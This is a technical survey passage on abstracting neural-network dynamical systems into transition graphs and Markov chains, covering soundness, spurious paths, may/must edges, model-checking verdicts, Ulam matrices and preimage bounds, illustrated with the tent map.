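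If a trajectory may leave the region and come back, the outside state needs an edge to every cell, or the graph will omit the return. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, build a similar transition graph with a separate set of edges for each control action, but no path leaves the outside state. That suits their problem because they count every state beyond the region as a failure, so what happens afterwards doesn't matter.

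### Why every trajectory is a path

Suppose the network starts at x₀ and produces x₁ = Φ(x₀), x₂ = Φ(x₁) and so on. Let iₖ be the index of the cell that contains xₖ. We claim that the sequence i₀, i₁, i₂, … is a path in the graph.

The proof is by induction. The first state lies in some cell, so the path has a starting point. Suppose the sequence is a path up to step k, with xₖ in cell iₖ. The next state Φ(xₖ) lies in the reachable set of that cell, and therefore in its enclosure. It also lies in cell iₖ₊₁, so the enclosure intersects that cell and the program has drawn an edge from cell iₖ to cell iₖ₊₁. If Φ(xₖ) lies outside the region, the same argument gives an edge to the outside state, where the path then stays.

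The graph is therefore sound. The proof uses only the facts that each enclosure contains the reachable set and that the cells and the outside state together cover everything. The network doesn't have to be continuous, and neither the cells nor the enclosures have to be small. Tabbara and colleagues use the same step in a longer induction that bounds how safely the system can reach its target from each cell.

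Every trajectory of the network follows a path in the transition graph, but a path may not match any trajectory. One of its edges may be spurious, meaning that the network never makes that transition. Or each edge may match a real transition, but no single trajectory makes all of them in order.

### What a loose enclosure adds

The tent map on thirds shows how much depends on the bounding method. The table counts only overlaps of positive length, as before.

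| Cell | Interval arithmetic | Successors | Linear bounds, lower slope 0 or 1 | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 2/3] | 1, 2 | [0, 2/3] | 1, 2 |
| 2 | [0, 4/3] | 1, 2, 3, outside | [2/3, 4/3] | 3, outside |
| 3 | [−2/3, 4/3] | 1, 2, 3, outside | [0, 2/3] | 1, 2 |

Interval arithmetic gives eight edges, while the exact graph has five. The spurious edges are 2→1, 2→2 and 3→3. (The graph with closed cells also had eight edges, but its three extra edges came from real border points and did not include 2→1.) From the interval graph, a program can no longer prove that the state always moves from cell 2 to cell 3, although it does.

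The linear bounds give the correct five edges between cells, even though their enclosure for cell 2 is twice as long as the reachable set. All of the excess lies above 1, where there are no cells, so it adds only an edge to the outside state. An engineer who has separately proved that the tent map sends [0, 1] into itself can first cut every enclosure down to [0, 1]. This removes the outside edges from both graphs, but interval arithmetic still gives eight edges between cells.

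Tabbara and colleagues use an even simpler enclosure. They assume a known Lipschitz constant L, so two outputs never differ by more than L times the difference between their inputs. They run the system once from the centre of the cell and draw a cube around the result, with a half-width of L times the largest half-width of the cell. The tent map has L = 2, which gives 1 ± 1/3 for cell 2, the same interval as the linear bounds. The enclosures for the other two cells are exact. However, the method needs a tight value of L. Multiplying the sizes of the weights layer by layer gives L ≤ 6 for this network, and with L = 6 every enclosure overlaps every cell. The graph then has all nine possible edges and proves nothing about where the state goes within [0, 1].

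A solver can remove all spurious edges by deciding, for each pair of cells, whether any state moves from the first to the second. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) does this for networks that choose among a few discrete actions, for example in a racing game or a sliding-tile puzzle. The state variables are whole numbers, and each cell contains all states for which the same conditions hold, from a list of conditions such as x ≥ y. The solver looks for a state in the first cell at which the network chooses an action that leads to the second. For example, if the network chooses an action that lowers x by 1 at the state x = y = 1, that state moves from the cell "x ≥ y" to the cell "x < y".

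The full question includes a constraint for every neuron, and solving it for every pair of cells took too long. Their program therefore first tries easier questions for which a "no" settles the matter:

- Could the action lead to the second cell if the network played no part?
- Does the network choose this action anywhere in the first cell?
- Is there a solution if the variables can also be fractions?

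Marabou, a solver made for ReLU networks, is well suited to the last question. The program also builds only the part of the graph reachable from the starting states. With these shortcuts, the method could outperform both a program that lists every reachable state and one that checks a limited number of steps.

### Real edges, false paths

Even if every edge is real, some paths may be spurious. Divide [0, 1] into the cells A = [0, 0.4) and B = [0.4, 1]. The tent map has all four possible edges, and a single state is enough to confirm each one:

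- A→A: 0.1 moves to 0.2.
- A→B: 0.3 moves to 0.6.
- B→B: 0.6 moves to 0.8.
- B→A: 0.9 moves to 0.2.

The graph therefore allows the path A, B, A, but no state follows it. Every state in A is below 0.4 and the map doubles it, so a state that moves from A to B lands below 0.8. Only states above 0.8 can move from B to A.

The number of spurious paths grows quickly with length. The graph allows any sequence of A and B, so it has 1,024 paths of ten cells. The tent map produces only the 351 that never contain A, B, A in a row. Nearly two thirds of the ten-cell paths are therefore spurious, and a more precise enclosure can't remove any of them.

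*Abstraction for Falsification* (Ball, Kupferman and Yorsh, 2005) defines two kinds of edge that together can guarantee that a path is real. A must-edge from cell i to cell j means that every state in i moves to j. A must− edge from i to j means that every state in j comes from some state in i. If a path consists of must− edges followed by must-edges, some trajectory follows it. We can find one by choosing any state in the cell where the two parts meet, tracing it backwards through the must− edges, and running it forwards through the must-edges. One edge that at least one state follows can also join the two parts, if we start from such a state.

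In the example, the tent map sends B onto the whole of [0, 1], so B→A is a must− edge. The path B, A, B is this edge followed by a real edge, so the path must be real. The sequence 0.85, 0.3, 0.6 follows it. The edge A→B is not must−, because no state in A reaches the part of B from 0.8 upwards, so the path A, B, A is not guaranteed to be real.

On the partition into thirds, the image of each cell fills whole cells. Apart from border points, all five edges are must−, so every finite path of the five-edge graph is real. Splitting B at 0.8 has the same effect on the other partition, because the image of A then covers A and the lower part of B, the image of the lower part covers all of B, and the image of the upper part covers A. The tent map has such borders because its formula is simple. The graph of a trained network will probably contain spurious paths even when a solver has confirmed every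 edge.

### Which verdicts hold for the network

Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, proved which conclusions about a small model also hold for the system it represents. They worked on computer programs and circuits, and their largest example was a circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states. Their model includes every transition of the system and may include extra ones, as does a sound transition graph.

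They first show that every path of the system corresponds to a path of the model, as in the proof above. They then show, for each temporal operator, that a statement about all paths holds for the system if it holds for the model, because the model's paths include every path of the system. The table gives the four possible cases.

| Type of statement | True on the graph | False on the graph |
|---|---|---|
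| "On all paths …" | True for the network | Undecided |
| "On some path …" | Undecided | False for the network |

A sound graph can prove safety statements such as "the state never enters the forbidden cells", because they are about all paths. If the graph contains a path to a forbidden cell, the network may still be safe, because the path may be spurious. Other statements, such as "the state can reach the goal", claim that at least one path exists. The graph can disprove such a statement if it contains no path to the goal, but it can't prove the statement, because any path it does contain may be spurious. Statements with "not" can be harder to classify. For example, "not all paths avoid the obstacle" means that at least one path hits the obstacle.

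A mixed statement can be true on the graph but false for the network, even when the graph has no spurious finite paths. The five-edge graph of the tent map has none, and on it the statement "wherever the state goes, it can still reach cell 3 later" is true because each cell has a path to cell 3. The statement is false for the network because a state that starts at 0, in cell 1, stays at 0. The path from cell 1 to cell 3 shows only that some state in cell 1 can reach cell 3, while the statement requires that every state can.

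Clarke and colleagues also identify a case in which all statements transfer in both directions. For every edge in the model, every state in the first cell must be able to move to every state in the second. A network map sends each state to only one next state, so it can meet this requirement only if the second cell is a single point. Even for programs, Clarke and colleagues found that the requirement generally allowed very little simplification. Their method also can't directly prove freedom from deadlock, meaning that the system can always continue, so one has to prove instead that the system will make progress. In a footnote, one author welcomes this because a system should be certain to do something useful, not merely capable of it.

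### Confirming what the graph leaves open

Marking must-edges in the graph as well can settle some of the undecided cases. The result is a modal transition system, in which the ordinary edges, or may-edges, show where the state might go and the must-edges show where it certainly goes. In *Abstraction-based Model Checking using Modal Transition Systems*, Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan used these systems to both prove and disprove statements of any type, including mixed ones.

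Godefroid's survey, *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking*, explains that checking a statement on a graph with may-edges and must-edges gives one of three verdicts. The verdict on "every next state satisfies p" is true if all may-edges lead to cells that satisfy p, false if some must-edge leads to a cell that violates it, and unknown otherwise. A program can find the verdict by running two ordinary model checks, one that resolves every uncertainty in favour of the statement and one that resolves every uncertainty against it. This takes about as much computation as ordinary model checking.

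In the five-edge graph, 2→3 is a must-edge, so the statement "the next state is not in cell 3" is false for every state in cell 2. For cell 1, the statement "the next state is in cell 1" has the verdict "unknown". Better bounds wouldn't change this verdict, because the statement is true for states below 1/6 and false for the rest. Ball and colleagues give such cases the separate verdict "mixed" when the graph can show that both kinds of state exist.

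The rule is sometimes too cautious. Every state in cell 1 moves to cell 1 or cell 2, but neither edge is a must-edge, so the rule gives "unknown" for "some next state is in cell 1 or 2". This is easy to fix for a network because each state has exactly one next state. "Some next state" and "every next state" therefore mean the same thing, and the graph proves the "every" version.

To certify a must-edge from i to j, a program checks whether the enclosure for cell i lies entirely inside cell j. This takes only one more comparison, but it needs a tighter enclosure than ordinary edges do. The linear bounds with slope 0 or 1 gave the right five edges, but they can't certify 2→3 because their enclosure for cell 2, [2/3, 4/3], doesn't fit inside cell 3. With slope 1/2, the enclosure is [2/3, 1], which fits.

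Must-edges are also rare when the network pulls neighbouring states apart. The tent map, for example, doubles distances on either side of its peak, so the image of a cell that doesn't contain the peak is twice as long as the cell and can't fit into another cell of the same size. A network that pulls states together, like a controller that steers towards a target, has many more must-edges.

A must− edge requires an under-approximation, a set guaranteed to lie inside the reachable set. If the network is continuous and has one coordinate, running it on two inputs can be enough. The tent map sends 1/2 to 1 and 1 to 0, so by continuity it sends some state in B to each value between 0 and 1. This argument fails with several coordinates.

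*Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues, 2025) computes both kinds of approximation for systems with random noise. Its under-approximation contains the cells in which every point can be reached from every state of the first cell under some value of the noise. Clarke and colleagues needed the same condition for their exact case. Without noise, the under-approximation is empty unless the network gives the same output throughout the first cell.

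The simplest remedy is to run the network. One trajectory that starts in the right cell and reaches the goal proves that some state in that cell can reach it, and one trajectory into a forbidden cell proves that the system is unsafe. A run doesn't prove anything about the other states in the cell, but one run is often enough to prove that some path exists.

Rounding errors can make long runs inaccurate. Starting from 0.3, the tent map soon alternates between 0.8 and 0.4 forever. A computer using standard double-precision numbers stores a value slightly different from 0.3, and each step doubles the difference. By step 55 the computed state is exactly 0, and it stays there. The run therefore seems to visit cell 1, which the real trajectory never does after its start. For long paths, a program should use exact fractions or compute an enclosure of the true state at each step.

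We can also test a particular path directly by enclosing the outputs of the whole first cell, keeping only the part inside the second cell, and continuing along the path. If nothing is left at any step, the path is spurious. For the path A, B, A, the outputs of A inside B are [0.4, 0.8), the outputs of this set are (0.4, 1], and none of these lie in A. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* uses such spurious paths to decide how to improve the model. If something is left at the end, the test is inconclusive because the enclosures may be too large, but it shows where to look for a starting state.

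### Two studies of handwriting

Yang and colleagues (February 2024) trained two handwriting networks, each with 20 ReLU neurons, on human demonstrations of two shapes, "Angle" and "P", from the public LASA data set. An entropy-based rule produced 28 cells for "Angle" and 27 for "P", with smaller cells where 20 random trajectories had left more samples.

In the second study, *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems*, published in November, Yang, Mo and Xiang (2024) divided the zone into pieces, merged those that one network could handle, and trained a separate 20-neuron network for each resulting piece. For the shape they analyse in detail, merging reduced 37 pieces to 12. Training took 0.62 milliseconds, compared with 26.6 for a single 200-neuron network, but the mean squared error was almost four times as large. They then made a new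 partition of 11 cells for the graph. If a cell overlaps several pieces, the program encloses the outputs for each part of the cell using the network for that piece, then combines the results. The next state can jump at the boundary between two networks, but this doesn't affect soundness because the proof doesn't use continuity.

The two studies report verdicts on six statements in computation tree logic, a temporal logic in which statements can refer to all paths or to some path:

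| Graph | Statement about paths from the starting cell | Reported verdict | Does it hold for the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, Angle | Some path reaches cell 12 | True | Undecided |
| February, Angle | On all paths, the next cell is 25 | True | Yes, if the graph is sound at the starting cell |
| February, P | Some path goes from cell 4 to cell 16 | True | Undecided |
| November | Some path reaches cell 2 | True | Undecided |
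| November | On all paths, the next cell is 4 | False | Undecided, unless the edges are exact |
| November | Some path goes from cell 6 to cell 7 | True | Undecided |

Four of the six statements require only that some path exists, and the graph contains one. Even in a sound graph, such a path proves nothing about the network. The path to cell 12, for example, might contain a spurious edge, or it might consist of real edges that no single trajectory can follow in sequence.

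The statement about cell 4 in the November study is false on the graph because the starting cell has an edge to a cell other than cell 4, possibly to itself. If this edge is real, meaning that some state in the starting cell takes it, the statement is also false for the network. Exact reachable sets would be enough to settle this, because a single step can't be a spurious combination of real edges. But the November paper doesn't state whether its reachable sets are exact, and the February paper names a verification toolbox but not the mode it ran in.

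The exact sets could easily have been computed. If the network's two inputs are the coordinates of the pen, 20 neurons divide the plane into at most 211 regions. A program can check them all for each cell to find the exact edges of the transition graph.

Running the networks would have settled even more. The November study generated 400 trajectories of 400 steps each to place the 11 cells. If one of them goes from the starting cell to cell 2, the first November statement is true for the network. A trajectory that moves from the starting cell to any cell other than 4 would confirm the second verdict, and one that moves from cell 6 to cell 7 would confirm the third. Neither paper reports such a check.

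Some statements are also worded inconsistently. For the Angle shape, the caption of the February results gives cell 27 as the starting cell, while the text gives cell 28. The formula for the P shape uses "until", but the text explains it with "next". In the November study, the table describes a path that starts in cell 9 and later goes from cell 6 to cell 7, while the text describes one that starts in cell 3 and later goes from cell 6 to cell 2. The four verdicts about some path remain undecided under either reading, but the starting cell matters for the February statement about cell 25, because that statement concerns only the edges that leave the starting cell.

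### Deleted loops and a missing state

The statement about cell 25 is the only one of the six that the graph could prove. If it holds on a sound graph, cell 25 is the starting cell's only successor, so the edge between them is a must-edge. But two features of the February graph can make it unsound.

The first is the deletion of self-loops. A self-loop appears when a cell's enclosure intersects the cell itself. Yang and colleagues distinguish two causes. Either the cell contains an invariant set, which is a set of states that the network never leaves, or the state moves too little in one step to leave the cell. They worry that loops of the second kind will make the model checker's results misleading, because the graph then has a path that stays in the cell forever. So they use sampled trajectories to decide which loops to delete.

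Their criterion assumes that if a cell contains no invariant set, no sampled trajectory has more than 100 states in it. Deleting a loop because no sampled trajectory exceeds this threshold relies on the converse, that such a cell contains no invariant set. The converse doesn't follow, as the tent map shows. Its fixed point 2/3 lies in the cell [0.6, 0.7]. A nearby trajectory's distance from 2/3 doubles at each step, so it would have to start within 10⁻³¹ of this point to spend more than 100 consecutive steps in the cell. Random samples would practically never do so. Deleting the loop on this evidence would also remove the trajectory that stays at 2/3 forever.

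Even if the cell contains no invariant set, the loop represents real moves. In the same cell, the tent map takes 0.65 to 0.7 and then to 0.6 before the state leaves for 0.8. A graph without the loop implies that the state leaves after one step. With a threshold of 100, the pen could take dozens of steps to cross a cell that it leaves in one step on the graph. If the program deletes a loop at the starting cell, the statement "the next cell is 25" may be true on the graph but false for the network.

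The deletion does less harm to statements without "next". If a trajectory visits cells 5, 5, 5 and 8, and a graph without the loop has the path 5, 8, then statements built only from "always", "eventually" and "until" are either true of both sequences or false of both. Nejati, Gurfinkel and Chechik point out in *Stuttering Abstraction for Model Checking* that giving up "next" allows smaller models. But leaving out "next" justifies the deletion only if every trajectory eventually leaves the cell, and samples can't prove that.

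A program can sometimes use enclosures to prove that no trajectory stays in a cell for ever. It encloses the cell's outputs, keeps the part that lies inside the cell, and repeats the process on that part. If nothing remains after n rounds, no trajectory has more than n consecutive states in the cell. For the tent map and the cell [0.2, 0.45], the first round leaves [0.4, 0.45] and the second leaves nothing, so a trajectory has at most two consecutive states there. The graph can then keep the cell's loop, with a rule that excludes paths that stay there for ever. Sağlam and colleagues use such rules, which they call fairness conditions, but derive them from noise, which a deterministic network doesn't have.

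The other weakness is that neither study has a state for points outside the working zone. Both assume that the motion stays inside it. In the February study, the zone is the box between the smallest and largest values in the data, and nothing in the construction prevents the network from leaving it. If an enclosure lies partly in cell 25 and partly outside the zone, the program records only the edge to cell 25. The statement "the next cell is 25" is then true in the model, although some states may leave the zone. If an enclosure lies entirely outside the zone, the cell has no outgoing edges, and any claim about all of its next states is true because there are none to contradict it.

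Yang and colleagues could remove both weaknesses with small changes, by adding an outside state and the graph's missing loops. The graph could still support the slightly weaker statement that the pen either stays in the starting cell forever or stays there until it enters cell 25. This statement concerns all paths and doesn't use "next". If the only edges from the starting cell lead to itself and to cell 25, the statement holds for every trajectory of the network that starts in that cell.

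## Transition probabilities when the network is deterministic

To turn a transition graph into a Markov chain, we assign a probability to each edge. Because the network is deterministic, these probabilities depend on how likely we consider each state in a cell to be. In cell 1 of the tent map, the probability of staying in the cell is 1/2 if all states are equally likely, and 1/4 if the likelihood of a state x is proportional to x.

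Ulam's method treats all states in a cell as equally likely. The preimage of cell j, written Φ⁻¹(Cⱼ), is the set of all states that the network sends into that cell. The Ulam matrix has the entries

P(i, j) = vol(Cᵢ ∩ Φ⁻¹(Cⱼ)) / vol(Cᵢ),

where vol means length for one coordinate, area for two and volume for three or more. Huang, Botvinick-Greenhouse and Yang (2026), in *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures*, allow any distribution in place of volume, such as the one that recorded trajectories follow. The entries then describe states with that distribution and no other.

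For the tent map on thirds, the Ulam matrix is:

| From | To cell 1 | To cell 2 | To cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

### Measuring the enclosure instead of the cell

A program that has built the transition graph already has an enclosure Eᵢ for each cell. It is tempting to use the share of the enclosure that lies in cell j,

vol(Eᵢ ∩ Cⱼ) / vol(Eᵢ),

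as the transition probability. These shares lie between 0 and 1, and each row adds up to 1 if we include the outside state. But they measure outputs, while the Ulam matrix measures inputs.

The two can differ even when the enclosure is exact. On the cell [1/4, 5/8], the tent map rises from 1/2 to 1 and falls back to 3/4, so the reachable set is [1/2, 1]. The target [3/4, 1] takes up half of this set, so the shortcut gives 1/2. But the states between 3/8 and 5/8 all land in the target, and they make up 2/3 of the cell. The difference comes from the fold at x = 1/2, because two states in the cell produce each output between 3/4 and 1, but only one produces each output below 3/4. The shortcut is too low for [3/4, 1] and too high for [1/2, 3/4], where it gives 1/2 and the true fraction is 1/3, so it is neither a lower bound nor an upper bound.

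The error can be larger when a ReLU network is constant on part of a cell. The network relu(x − 1/2) maps half of [0, 1] to 0. Its reachable set is [0, 1/2], and the interval [0, 1/10] covers one fifth of that set but receives three fifths of the states. If a network with two coordinates maps a whole cell onto a line, the reachable set has zero area and the shortcut divides zero by zero.

A loose enclosure introduces another error by giving probability to regions that no state in the starting cell reaches. Interval arithmetic on the thirds, clipped to [0, 1], gives the enclosure [0, 1] for both cell 2 and cell 3, so the shortcut fills both rows with 1/3. This changes the long-run distribution, the cell probabilities that stay the same after another step of the chain. For the Ulam matrix it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is also correct for the tent map, since almost every trajectory spends equal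 time in intervals of equal length. For the shortcut it is (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), so the chain spends a fifth of its time in cell 3 instead of the network's third.

Using smaller cells doesn't correct such entries. To the right of 1/2, interval arithmetic encloses every cell's outputs in an interval three times as long as the reachable set, however small the cell is. Except where the interval is clipped, two thirds of the weight goes to points that no state in the cell reaches. The matrices of Yang and colleagues don't have this problem because they contain only zeros and ones.

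### Bounding an entry through its preimage

An enclosure determines an entry of the Ulam matrix only if it misses cell j, which makes the entry 0, or lies inside cell j, which makes it 1. Otherwise the entry could be anything from 0 to 1. Even an exact reachable set that covers cell j doesn't show whether most states or hardly any land there. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, likewise note that approximations of the outputs cannot verify what proportion of the inputs satisfies a condition.

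If the reachable set is exact, a Lipschitz constant L can help bound the entry. With one coordinate, the network stretches lengths by at most L, so outputs that fill a length s must come from inputs that fill at least s/L. For the cell [1/4, 5/8] with L = 2, the reachable set has length 1/4 inside the target and 1/4 outside it. The inputs that map to each part therefore fill a length of at least 1/8. Since the cell has length 3/8, the entry is between 1/3 and 2/3. With d coordinates, the divisor becomes Lᵈ and the bounds quickly weaken.

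Tighter bounds require an approximation of the preimage itself. If a set A lies inside Cᵢ ∩ Φ⁻¹(Cⱼ) and a set B contains it, then

vol(A) / vol(Cᵢ) ≤ P(i, j) ≤ vol(B) / vol(Cᵢ).

The linear bounds that enclose a network's outputs can also produce A and B. Inequalities on the output, such as Φ(x) ≥ 3/4, define cell j. Wherever a lower bound on Φ is at least 3/4, the true output is too, so those states belong to A. Wherever an upper bound is below 3/4, the true output is also below 3/4, so B need not include those states. Both bounds are affine in x, so A and B are polytopes (bounded sets with flat sides).

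For the cell [1/4, 5/8] and the target [3/4, 1] from before, only the condition T(x) ≥ 3/4 matters, because the tent map never exceeds 1. The neuron relu(x − 1/2) is unstable, and its upper line gives the lower bound 2x/3 + 1/3 on the output. This bound reaches 3/4 only at the right end of the cell, so A has length zero. The upper bound 2x is at least 3/4 from x = 3/8 onwards, so B is [3/8, 5/8]. The entry therefore lies between 0 and 2/3.

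The cell can now be cut in half at 7/16. On the left half, the neuron is inactive and the bounds are exact, which adds [3/8, 7/16] to A. On the right half, the lower bound becomes 7/6 − 2x/3, which is at least 3/4 throughout, so the whole half belongs to A. These two pieces of A have a total length of 1/4, so the lower bound on the entry rises to the entry's true value, 2/3.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, automate this procedure:

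1. Compute a polytope for the whole region and adjust the slopes of the linear bounds by gradient descent, to make A larger or B smaller.
2. Choose the subregion with the largest estimated difference in volume between the preimage and its approximation.
3. Split that subregion, either by halving the range of one input or by the sign of one neuron's pre-activation, and compute a new polytope for each part.
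4. Repeat the last two steps until the total volume reaches a target or the program reaches its iteration limit.

The program estimates volumes from random points. Counting the points inside a polytope gives no useful gradient, so for the first step the program replaces the count with a smooth function of how far each point is from violating the inequalities. Sampling errors can lead to poor slopes or splits, but they can't make A or B incorrect.

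The approximations are valid no matter when the program stops. *PREMAP* also proves that, without the random optimisation, splitting never reduces the volume of A. For ReLU networks, splitting by neurons eventually gives the exact preimage, because the network is affine on each part once the program has fixed the sign of every neuron.

A program also needs the exact volume of the polytopes to guarantee a matrix entry. The 2023 algorithm estimates the volume first and computes it exactly only when the estimate reaches the required proportion. The algorithm in *PREMAP* checks only the estimate against that proportion, although its proof of soundness assumes the exact volume. The earlier version is therefore the better choice for a finite model.

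Both papers verify proportions using only under-approximations, because a lower bound is enough to show that a condition holds for at least a given share of the inputs. A matrix entry also needs an upper bound, which the over-approximation B provides. Since each row adds up to 1, another upper bound is 1 minus the sum of the lower bounds of all other entries in the row.

The table shows the ratio of each approximation's volume to the preimage's volume, which would be 1 for an exact result. The program stopped at targets of 0.90 and 1.10 for the first two tasks and 0.75 and 1.25 for the others, so the ratios don't show the best precision it could reach. For the last three tasks, the table gives the largest input region tested.

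| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Ratio for A | Time for A | Ratio for B | Time for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space (average) | 2 | 20 | 0.945 | 1.1 s | 1.081 | 1.1 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (average) | 4, one fixed | 21 | 0.908 | 10.8 s | 1.041 | 1.0 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 128 | 0.755 | 31 s | 1.246 | 11 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 128 | 0.751 | 76 s | 1.249 | 72 s |
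| Flying in formation | 8 | 512 | 0.750 | 590 s | 1.244 | 42 s |

An exact method took 53 minutes on average for the parking task and 106 minutes for collision avoidance, and it couldn't handle the larger networks. The ratios are estimates because the volume of the true preimage comes from sampling.

If an entry's true value is 0.4, bounds of 0.75 and 1.25 times that value place it between 0.3 and 0.5. That is much more informative than the interval from 0 to 1, but each entry takes several seconds to compute. With 1,000 cells and five successors each, ten seconds per entry would take about 14 hours in sequence. Small cells should take less time than the large regions in these tests because fewer neurons are unstable on them, but a target cell with d coordinates imposes 2d inequalities, while the pole-balancing test had only one.

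For one region of the pole-balancing task, the verifier α,β-CROWN took 6.9 seconds to report that the controller does not choose the required action everywhere in that region. The preimage program took 3.6 seconds to find two polytopes on which the controller does choose that action, and they covered an estimated 94.9 per cent of the exact preimage.

### Estimating an entry by sampling

A simpler method is to draw N random states from cell i, run the network once on each, and find the fraction that land in cell j. This fraction estimates P(i, j) with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true probability. For p = 2/3 and N = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.015, so a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.03 to either side of the estimate.

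A whole matrix needs more samples, because more estimates give more chances for a large error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 88,000 samples per cell are enough to put all million entries of a 1,000-cell matrix within 0.01 of their true values, with 95 per cent confidence. This takes 88 million runs, which is feasible for a small network. *Discretization of transfer operators using a sparse hierarchical tensor basis* (Junge and Koltai, 2018) gives the general rule that the total number of samples grows with the number of cells and with the inverse square of the permitted error. With ten divisions per coordinate, each extra coordinate therefore requires ten times as many samples.

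The samples also have to follow the intended distribution. States from recorded trajectories cluster where the system spends most of its time, so they estimate a different matrix from states drawn evenly over the cell. Recorded states may also leave some cells almost empty. Huang and colleagues recommend a partition that puts the same number of samples in every cell, because this limits the largest standard deviation in the matrix.

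Sampling is the practical choice for most entries, but it can't prove that an entry is zero. If none of 1,000 samples lands in cell j, the entry could still be as large as 0.003 at the 95 per cent confidence level. The edge to cell j must therefore stay in the transition graph until an enclosure or a solver rules it out.

### Why correct entries can give wrong predictions

Even with exact entries, the Markov chain can be wrong about what happens over several steps. Take the cells A = [0, 0.4) and B = [0.4, 1] of the tent map. Half of A stays in A and half moves to B, while a third of B moves to A and two thirds stay in B. For a chain that starts in A, the probability of being in A two steps later is

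1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/3 = 5/12.

The first term is for the path A, A, A and the second for A, B, A. Under the tent map, the states in A that are back in A after two steps are those below 0.1, which make up 1/4 of the cell, equal to the first term. The second term, 1/6, is the weight of a spurious path.

The chain assigns a positive probability to this path because it does not record where in B the state arrived. States that enter B from A always land below 0.8, and none return to A from there, but the chain treats the state as equally likely to be anywhere in B. Huang and colleagues prove that one step of the chain is the same as spreading the probability evenly over each cell, applying the map exactly, and spreading the result evenly over each cell again. The extra spreading between steps causes the error.

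Tighter bounds on the entries don't help. The true entry for B to A is 1/3, so a narrow interval containing it excludes 0, but the probability is 0 for states that have just come from A. Some states in B move to A and others don't, so an interval that covers every possible distribution within B has to run from 0 to 1. For a deterministic network, an interval Markov model that is sound for every starting state can therefore contain only 0, 1 and the full interval [0, 1], which reachable sets already provide. Noise can make narrower intervals possible.

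One remedy is to calculate probabilities over several steps directly. Applying the network twice gives a deeper network, and the part of A that this network maps into A is [0, 0.1). This gives the correct probability of 1/4 without using the matrix. But the deeper network has more unstable neurons, and the program must do a separate calculation for each number of steps.

The other remedy is to let each state of the chain record the previous cell as well as the present one. In the example, the state that records a move from A to B then has probability 0 of moving to A, which removes the spurious path. The model becomes larger, with one state for each edge of the old graph, and recording more past cells enlarges it further.

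In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) measured how much memory such a chain needs in a related setting. They trained small transformers, networks that predict the next item of a sequence from the earlier ones, on one coordinate of a physical system, with its values divided into bins. They then tested the transformers on a different system and looked for the Markov chain that best matched the predictions. The number of past values this chain used grew in proportion to the dimension of the new system's long-run motion. Part of that memory makes up for the coordinates the transformer doesn't see, so we can't infer from this result how much memory a model of the full state needs.

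### When the chain is exact

For some partitions, spreading the probability evenly within each cell between steps introduces no error. If the network turns a uniform distribution on any cell into one that is uniform within each cell it reaches, the chain gives the correct probability for every path from a uniformly distributed start. For a one-dimensional piecewise linear map, this happens whenever the map sends every cell border and every kink to a cell border, because each straight piece then covers whole cells evenly. Mathematicians call these Markov partitions, though they usually also require that the map doesn't fold any cell.

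The partition into thirds satisfies this condition for the tent map, because 1/3 and 2/3 both map to 2/3 and the kink at 1/2 maps to 1. The other partition also satisfies it once we split B at 0.8, and the chain on the resulting cells [0, 0.4), [0.4, 0.8) and [0.8, 1] gives the correct two-step return probability of 1/4. The shortcut is still wrong on these cells, even with exact reachable sets. It sends 1/3 of the middle cell to the last cell instead of 1/2, which changes the long-run distribution from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/3, 1/2, 1/6).

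A trained network is unlikely to have such a partition with a manageable number of cells. If the image of each kink is added as a border, the image of that new border must also be a border, and this process may never end. With several coordinates, the borders are lines or surfaces, and the network usually bends them into shapes that don't fit a grid.

### Convergence as the cells shrink

Huang and colleagues prove that, even without a Markov partition, the chain's density after one step approaches the true density as the largest cell diameter goes to zero, whatever the starting density. The same holds for any fixed number of steps, because neither the map nor the chain can increase the total difference between two densities. The theorem does not give the cell size needed for a given error. It also assumes that the map never sends a set of positive volume to a set of zero volume, which is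 false for a ReLU network that is constant on part of the region.

The long-run distribution is harder to approximate because small errors can accumulate over infinitely many steps. Ulam conjectured that if an interval map has exactly one stationary density, meaning one that the map leaves unchanged, the chain's long-run distributions converge to it. According to Junge and Koltai, Li proved this for piecewise continuous, expanding interval maps, which pull neighbouring states apart, and Ding and Zhou proved the corresponding result for several coordinates. Junge and Koltai describe the general conditions for convergence as an open question, and note that adding a suitable small random disturbance to the map can ensure convergence.

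The tent map is expanding, and its Ulam chain has the correct long-run distribution on every partition. With the cells A and B, the chain's long-run probabilities are 2/5 and 3/5, equal to the cells' lengths, but its two-step return probability is wrong. So a correct long-run distribution is not evidence that the chain's paths are realistic.

Unlike expanding maps, many controllers steer neighbouring states towards the same target. If every trajectory ends at one point, no stationary density exists, so Ulam's conjecture doesn't apply. The results for expanding maps then can't be used to judge the chain, although the controller may be easy to analyse in other ways.

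Even where the method converges, the number of cells it needs limits its use. Junge and Koltai state that reducing the approximation error to the order of 1/n takes about nᵈ cells for d coordinates, so halving the error with six coordinates takes 64 times as many cells. Their sparse version of Ulam's method needs far fewer elements for a similar error if the density is smooth enough, but these elements can't serve as the states of a transition graph because they are overlapping functions with positive and negative parts.

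## Probability bounds when there is noise or a random policy

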